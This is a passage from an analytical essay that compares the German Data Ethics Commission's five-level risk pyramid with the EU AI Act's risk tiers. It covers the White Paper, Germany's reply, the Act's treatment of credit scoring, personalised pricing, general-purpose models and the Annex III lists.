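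Grimme found some of the recommendations very cautious and vague, a fair criticism of the many optional measures at Levels 2 to 4. He was especially sceptical about labels for social bots, the automated accounts on social networks. Someone who runs a manipulative bot anonymously from outside Europe has no reason to label it, and a platform that can recognise a dangerous bot can delete it. The labelling duty would work for a bank's chatbot, whose operator is known and wants to obey the law, but it would hardly affect the people who do the most harm.

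According to Krafft and Zweig, the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) had called for a stricter rule before the Opinion appeared, under which operators would register every algorithmic decision-making system with a supervisory body. Krafft and Zweig thought registration was unnecessary for Class 0 and worth considering only from Class 3. The DEK didn't propose a general register either, and it offered disclosure to supervisors from Level 2 only as an option. This reduces paperwork for operators of low-risk systems such as drinks machines. But an operator who wrongly assigns its system to Level 1 would publish nothing and report to nobody, so the authority would probably learn of the mistake only after someone had complained.

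## How far did the pyramid shape the EU AI Act?

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Like the DEK's scheme, it covers all sectors, leaves most systems alone and bans a few. The European Commission, which drafted the law, mentioned the pyramid in at least two preparatory documents, both times as a reason for the EU to act rather than as a model to follow.

### The White Paper and Germany's reply

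The European Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, less than four months after the Opinion. The White Paper noted that the DEK "has called for a five-level risk-based system of regulation", ranging from no rules for the most harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. It then mentioned a Danish data ethics seal and a voluntary certification system in Malta, and warned that the internal market could fragment without a common EU approach. This was an odd use of the Opinion, because the DEK had asked for an EU regulation rather than a separate German law, and the European Commission was considering an EU regulation too.

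The White Paper had only two categories, high-risk and everything else. An AI application would normally be high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but not the second. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, would always count as high-risk. The new requirements would apply only to high-risk applications, and the White Paper had no category for banned applications.

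The German federal government objected to this division in its reply. It wanted more than two levels, graded by the severity and likelihood of harm, and asked the European Commission to work them out with the member states. It doubted that existing law was enough for everything below "high" risk, though it wanted no specific controls on harmless applications. It also said the sector test should be reconsidered because it needed exceptions from the start, and suggested examining bans on certain uses.

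Much of this resembles the Opinion, including the word "Schädigungspotenzial" (potential for harm). But the government did not name the DEK or ask for five levels in its reply.

### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) had four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and all other systems. It dropped the sector test. The Commission's accompanying *Impact Assessment* (2021) explained that broad sectors were a poor guide to risk, since a court's document management system is low-risk even though justice is a risky field.

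Germany therefore got more than two tiers, but not the graded scale it had asked for. All high-risk systems still faced the same requirements. The additions were a ban on the highest-risk uses and a few transparency duties, mainly for chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video).

The impact assessment mentions the DEK in almost the same words as the White Paper, again as a sign of fragmentation. It also lists ten criteria for deciding which uses are high-risk. Several match the DEK's, including the extent of the harm, the number of people affected and whether the outcome is reversible. Another, whether people can opt out of the system, is closer to the second axis of Krafft and Zweig's matrix. However, anyone drawing up a risk test would probably think of severity, scale and reversibility, so the overlap is weak evidence of the DEK's influence.

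### Evidence of influence and rival sources

The most direct claim of influence comes from the DEK's co-chair, Wendehorst, who said in 2024 that the EU legislator had drawn on the DEK's theoretical concepts, including the criticality pyramid and the risk-based approach. She knows both the DEK's report and the AI Act well, but she was judging the success of her own commission, and her slides cite no document or conversation as evidence.

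Paul Nemitz, the DEK member from the European Commission's justice directorate, could have taken the idea to Brussels, but he could equally have brought ideas from Brussels to Berlin. His membership shows that the two institutions were in contact, but it doesn't show which influenced the other. The Commission's digital policy directorate, rather than his own, led the work on the AI proposal.

The diagrams are better evidence. In 2021 European Commission officials presented their proposal with a four-layer pyramid coloured red, orange, yellow and green. Wendehorst remarked on its similar shape and colours in a set of slides from the same year, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. In *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), researchers at the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble likewise describe the Commission's reasoning as closely aligned with the DEK's. They think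 the newer diagram was also meant to reassure companies that most AI belongs in the wide, lightly regulated base. But the DEK's members made the same point with their large green area, so this is another similarity.

The resemblance between the two pyramids seems unlikely to be a coincidence, because the European Commission had known of the five levels for more than a year when it proposed the Act. But officials could have borrowed the pyramid only to explain the Act and drawn its contents from elsewhere.

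Much of the high-risk tier comes from EU product safety law rather than the pyramid. The European Commission wrote in its impact assessment that it would build the AI law on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's standard method for regulating goods such as toys and electrical appliances. Under this framework, the law sets general requirements and standards bodies fill in the technical details. The manufacturer has to show before sale that the product conforms, and authorities monitor the market afterwards. Under the AI Act, if a machine already needs an outside inspection, an AI component responsible for its safety is automatically high-risk. The DEK had not proposed any similar automatic link.

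The AI Act had other precedents for sorting by risk. The GDPR already required a special assessment for data processing with a "high risk" to people's rights. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal authorities have had to follow since April 2020, sorts systems into four impact levels with increasing duties. European Commission officials discussed the Canadian system but rejected its algorithmic impact assessment for the EU because users would normally have to carry out a data protection assessment anyway. The European Parliament proposed its own list of high-risk uses in October 2020.

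The pyramid probably influenced how the European Commission presented the AI Act's risk tiers, and may have helped the case for more than two. There is much weaker evidence that it determined what companies must do within each tier.

### Five levels and four tiers

The Act has no counterpart to the DEK's middle levels, as a comparison with the final text shows.

| DEK level | Nearest tier in the Act | Main difference |
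|---|---|---|
| 1: zero or negligible potential for harm | Minimal risk, with no specific requirements for the system | The Act's tier is much larger |
| 2: some potential for harm | Usually minimal risk | No published risk assessment; labelling only in particular cases |
| 3: regular or significant potential for harm | High-risk, if the use is on a list | The provider usually checks its own system; the DEK considered approval by an authority |
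| 4: serious potential for harm | High-risk, if the use is on a list | The same tier as Level 3; no live interface and no general duty to publish the model |
| 5: untenable potential for harm | Prohibited practices | The Act bans named practices and excludes military systems |

The Act's transparency tier resembles Level 2 of the pyramid, but its duties can apply alongside those of other tiers. A chatbot, for example, must be identified as a machine even if it is also a high-risk system. In this respect the tier corresponds to the DEK's separate labelling rule, which also applied at every level.

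A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The bank must have a human oversee the system. Article 27 also requires it to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and to report the results to the authority. The European Commission rejected requiring such an assessment in 2021, but the final Act requires one from public bodies and some private users. The German Data Ethics Commission would have required the bank to publish a risk assessment.

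Personalised retail pricing, as the DEK described it in its example, probably belonged at Level 3, or at Level 4 if the seller dominated its market. Annex III of the Act covers pricing only for life and health insurance, so a shop that estimates what each customer would pay for a tent is normally in the minimal-risk tier. Car insurance based on a "black box" in the vehicle, which had worried the DEK, is not on the list either. The Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities could apply in extreme cases. Other EU law requires online shops to tell consumers when they have personalised a price automatically, but that is closer to a Level 2 label than to approval by an authority.

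Autonomous weapons, the DEK's example for Level 5, fall outside the Act's tiers because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Officials explained in 2021 that military use falls under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which has its own rules. The European Parliament wanted to list autonomous military systems as high-risk. The Act's bans more closely resemble the misuses of data that the DEK condemned in Recommendation 1, such as exploiting vulnerable people.

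The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. The original bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for new general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the duty to disclose chatbots since August 2026. The text adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses in Annex III and August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

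### Wendehorst's objections and the final text

In 2021 Wendehorst welcomed the proposal overall and found many of the DEK's points in it, including the risk-based approach and supervision by sectoral authorities. But she warned that the similar colours should not distract from "very important differences". The legislators have since removed or reduced some of these differences.

**Explanations.** She criticised the proposal because it required information only for the business using the system and no explanation for the person affected by a decision. Article 86 now gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected loan applicant can ask the bank what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.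 A customer of the online shop has no such right, because the shop's pricing system is not high-risk. The article also excludes critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The proposed Act contained neither individual rights nor private enforcement. Under the final Act, anyone can complain to the supervisory authority, and consumer associations can bring representative actions over infringements that harm consumers. This brings the Act closer to the DEK, which wanted associations and competitors to be able to sue. But the Act itself gives victims no claim to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

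**Consumers and society.** Wendehorst asked why the ban on manipulation covered only physical or psychological harm. The final Act refers to "significant harm", which can include financial harm. She also asked why only public authorities were forbidden to use social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The final Act forbids private companies to use it too. She had questioned the absence of emotion recognition from the high-risk list; the Act now includes it there and largely bans it in workplaces and schools. The legislators also added systems meant to influence elections to the list.

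The Act still relies less on outside checks than the DEK had proposed. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance, and outside bodies are involved mainly in biometrics and in products that already needed an inspection. The officials had argued in 2021 that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. That was a fair reason for caution, but providers of credit scores still assess their own systems at the stage where the DEK had considered approval by an authority.

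**Sectoral lists.** The high-risk category still depends on a list of fields and uses, despite the Act's horizontal form.

The Act's definition of AI has moved further from the DEK's approach. The definition in the proposal, which Wendehorst called "extremely broad and flexible", covered a similar range of systems to the DEK's term "algorithmic systems". The final definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A bank could therefore avoid the Act by using a points table written by hand, the loophole the DEK had tried to close.

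By 2024 Wendehorst was broadly satisfied. She found that lawmakers had addressed the overwhelming majority of the DEK's 75 recommendations in some form, often in EU laws other than the AI Act, such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That is a generous standard, though, because it includes measures that depart from what the DEK recommended. She marked personalised risk assessment as one of the unsolved topics. She also noted that most of the action had come from the EU, and that Germany itself had acted almost only where interest groups had applied considerable pressure.

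### Where do general-purpose models belong?

Both the DEK and the European Commission judged a system by its use. This became difficult once companies began selling general-purpose AI models, which can write a poem, sort job applications or advise a patient. The European Commission had not anticipated these models in its 2021 proposal. Member state governments were already discussing a short section on general-purpose systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament then pressed for stronger rules.

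According to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, some negotiators wanted to classify all such systems as high-risk. Others objected that most everyday uses, such as writing fiction, are harmless. The compromise was a separate set of duties for the models themselves. Their developers must generally document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. In early 2024 the European Commission thought probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded this threshold.

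The amount of computation roughly indicates what a model can do, but not who will use it or for what. The model and each use of it can therefore be classified separately. If a software company builds a credit score on the model, the score is high-risk and the company has the duties of that tier, while the model's developer has separate duties. Using the same model to write poems falls in a lower tier, but the developer's duties stay the same.

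The Grenoble researchers tried to fit systemic risk into the pyramid anyway and placed it below high risk. They argued that nobody knows whether these risks will materialise, and that the duties are lighter, with no conformity assessment needed before release. Some colleagues wanted it above high risk, since a failure could spread through society. The researchers also had to draw the layer unusually small so that its two models would not appear to outnumber all the high-risk systems.

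Their first argument is weak by the DEK's own measure, which combines likelihood with severity. The Act's recitals mention help with making biological weapons and loss of control over models, and harm that severe could rank above a wrongly refused loan even if it is unlikely. The duties are lighter, but this reflects a political compromise and does not establish how dangerous the models are. Wendehorst's 2024 slides give general-purpose AI a separate label, "generality risk", which seems more accurate than placing it anywhere on a scale of uses.

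### Tiers fixed by lists

The DEK wanted a test to measure each system's potential for harm. Under the Act, legislators did most of the classifying in advance. European Commission officials started from 132 examples of AI use in a draft international technical report, added cases from other sources, and applied their ten criteria to choose the first list. They admitted in their impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. They also considered letting providers assess their own risk under general criteria, which might have caught dangerous uses missing from the list. They rejected this because it would raise companies' costs and leave them unsure whether the law applied to them.

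The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is a good answer to Bitkom's complaint that nobody could apply words such as "serious". A company can look up credit scoring there and find its tier. The disadvantage is that the amount of harm a system actually does hardly affects its tier. Suppose one bank's scoring system leads it to wrongly refuse 1 in 1,000 creditworthy applicants, and a person reviews every refusal, while another bank wrongly refuses 50 in 1,000 with hardly any review. Both scoring systems are high-risk. A dominant shop's pricing system is not high-risk, even if it overcharges millions of customers and they lose more in total than the refused applicants do.

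Under Article 6, the provider of a listed system can avoid the high-risk tier by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the more careful bank cannot use it for its credit score. A proper human review could have moved the system to a lower level under the DEK's approach, but the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems and keeps them in that tier even when they have it.

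The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight areas already there, such as employment, education and essential services. When it does, it must consider, among other things, the imbalance of power between the operator and the people affected, a criterion that resembles the DEK's concern about market power. Ordinary retail is not one of the eight areas, so the Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act before a dominant shop's personalised prices could count as high-risk.
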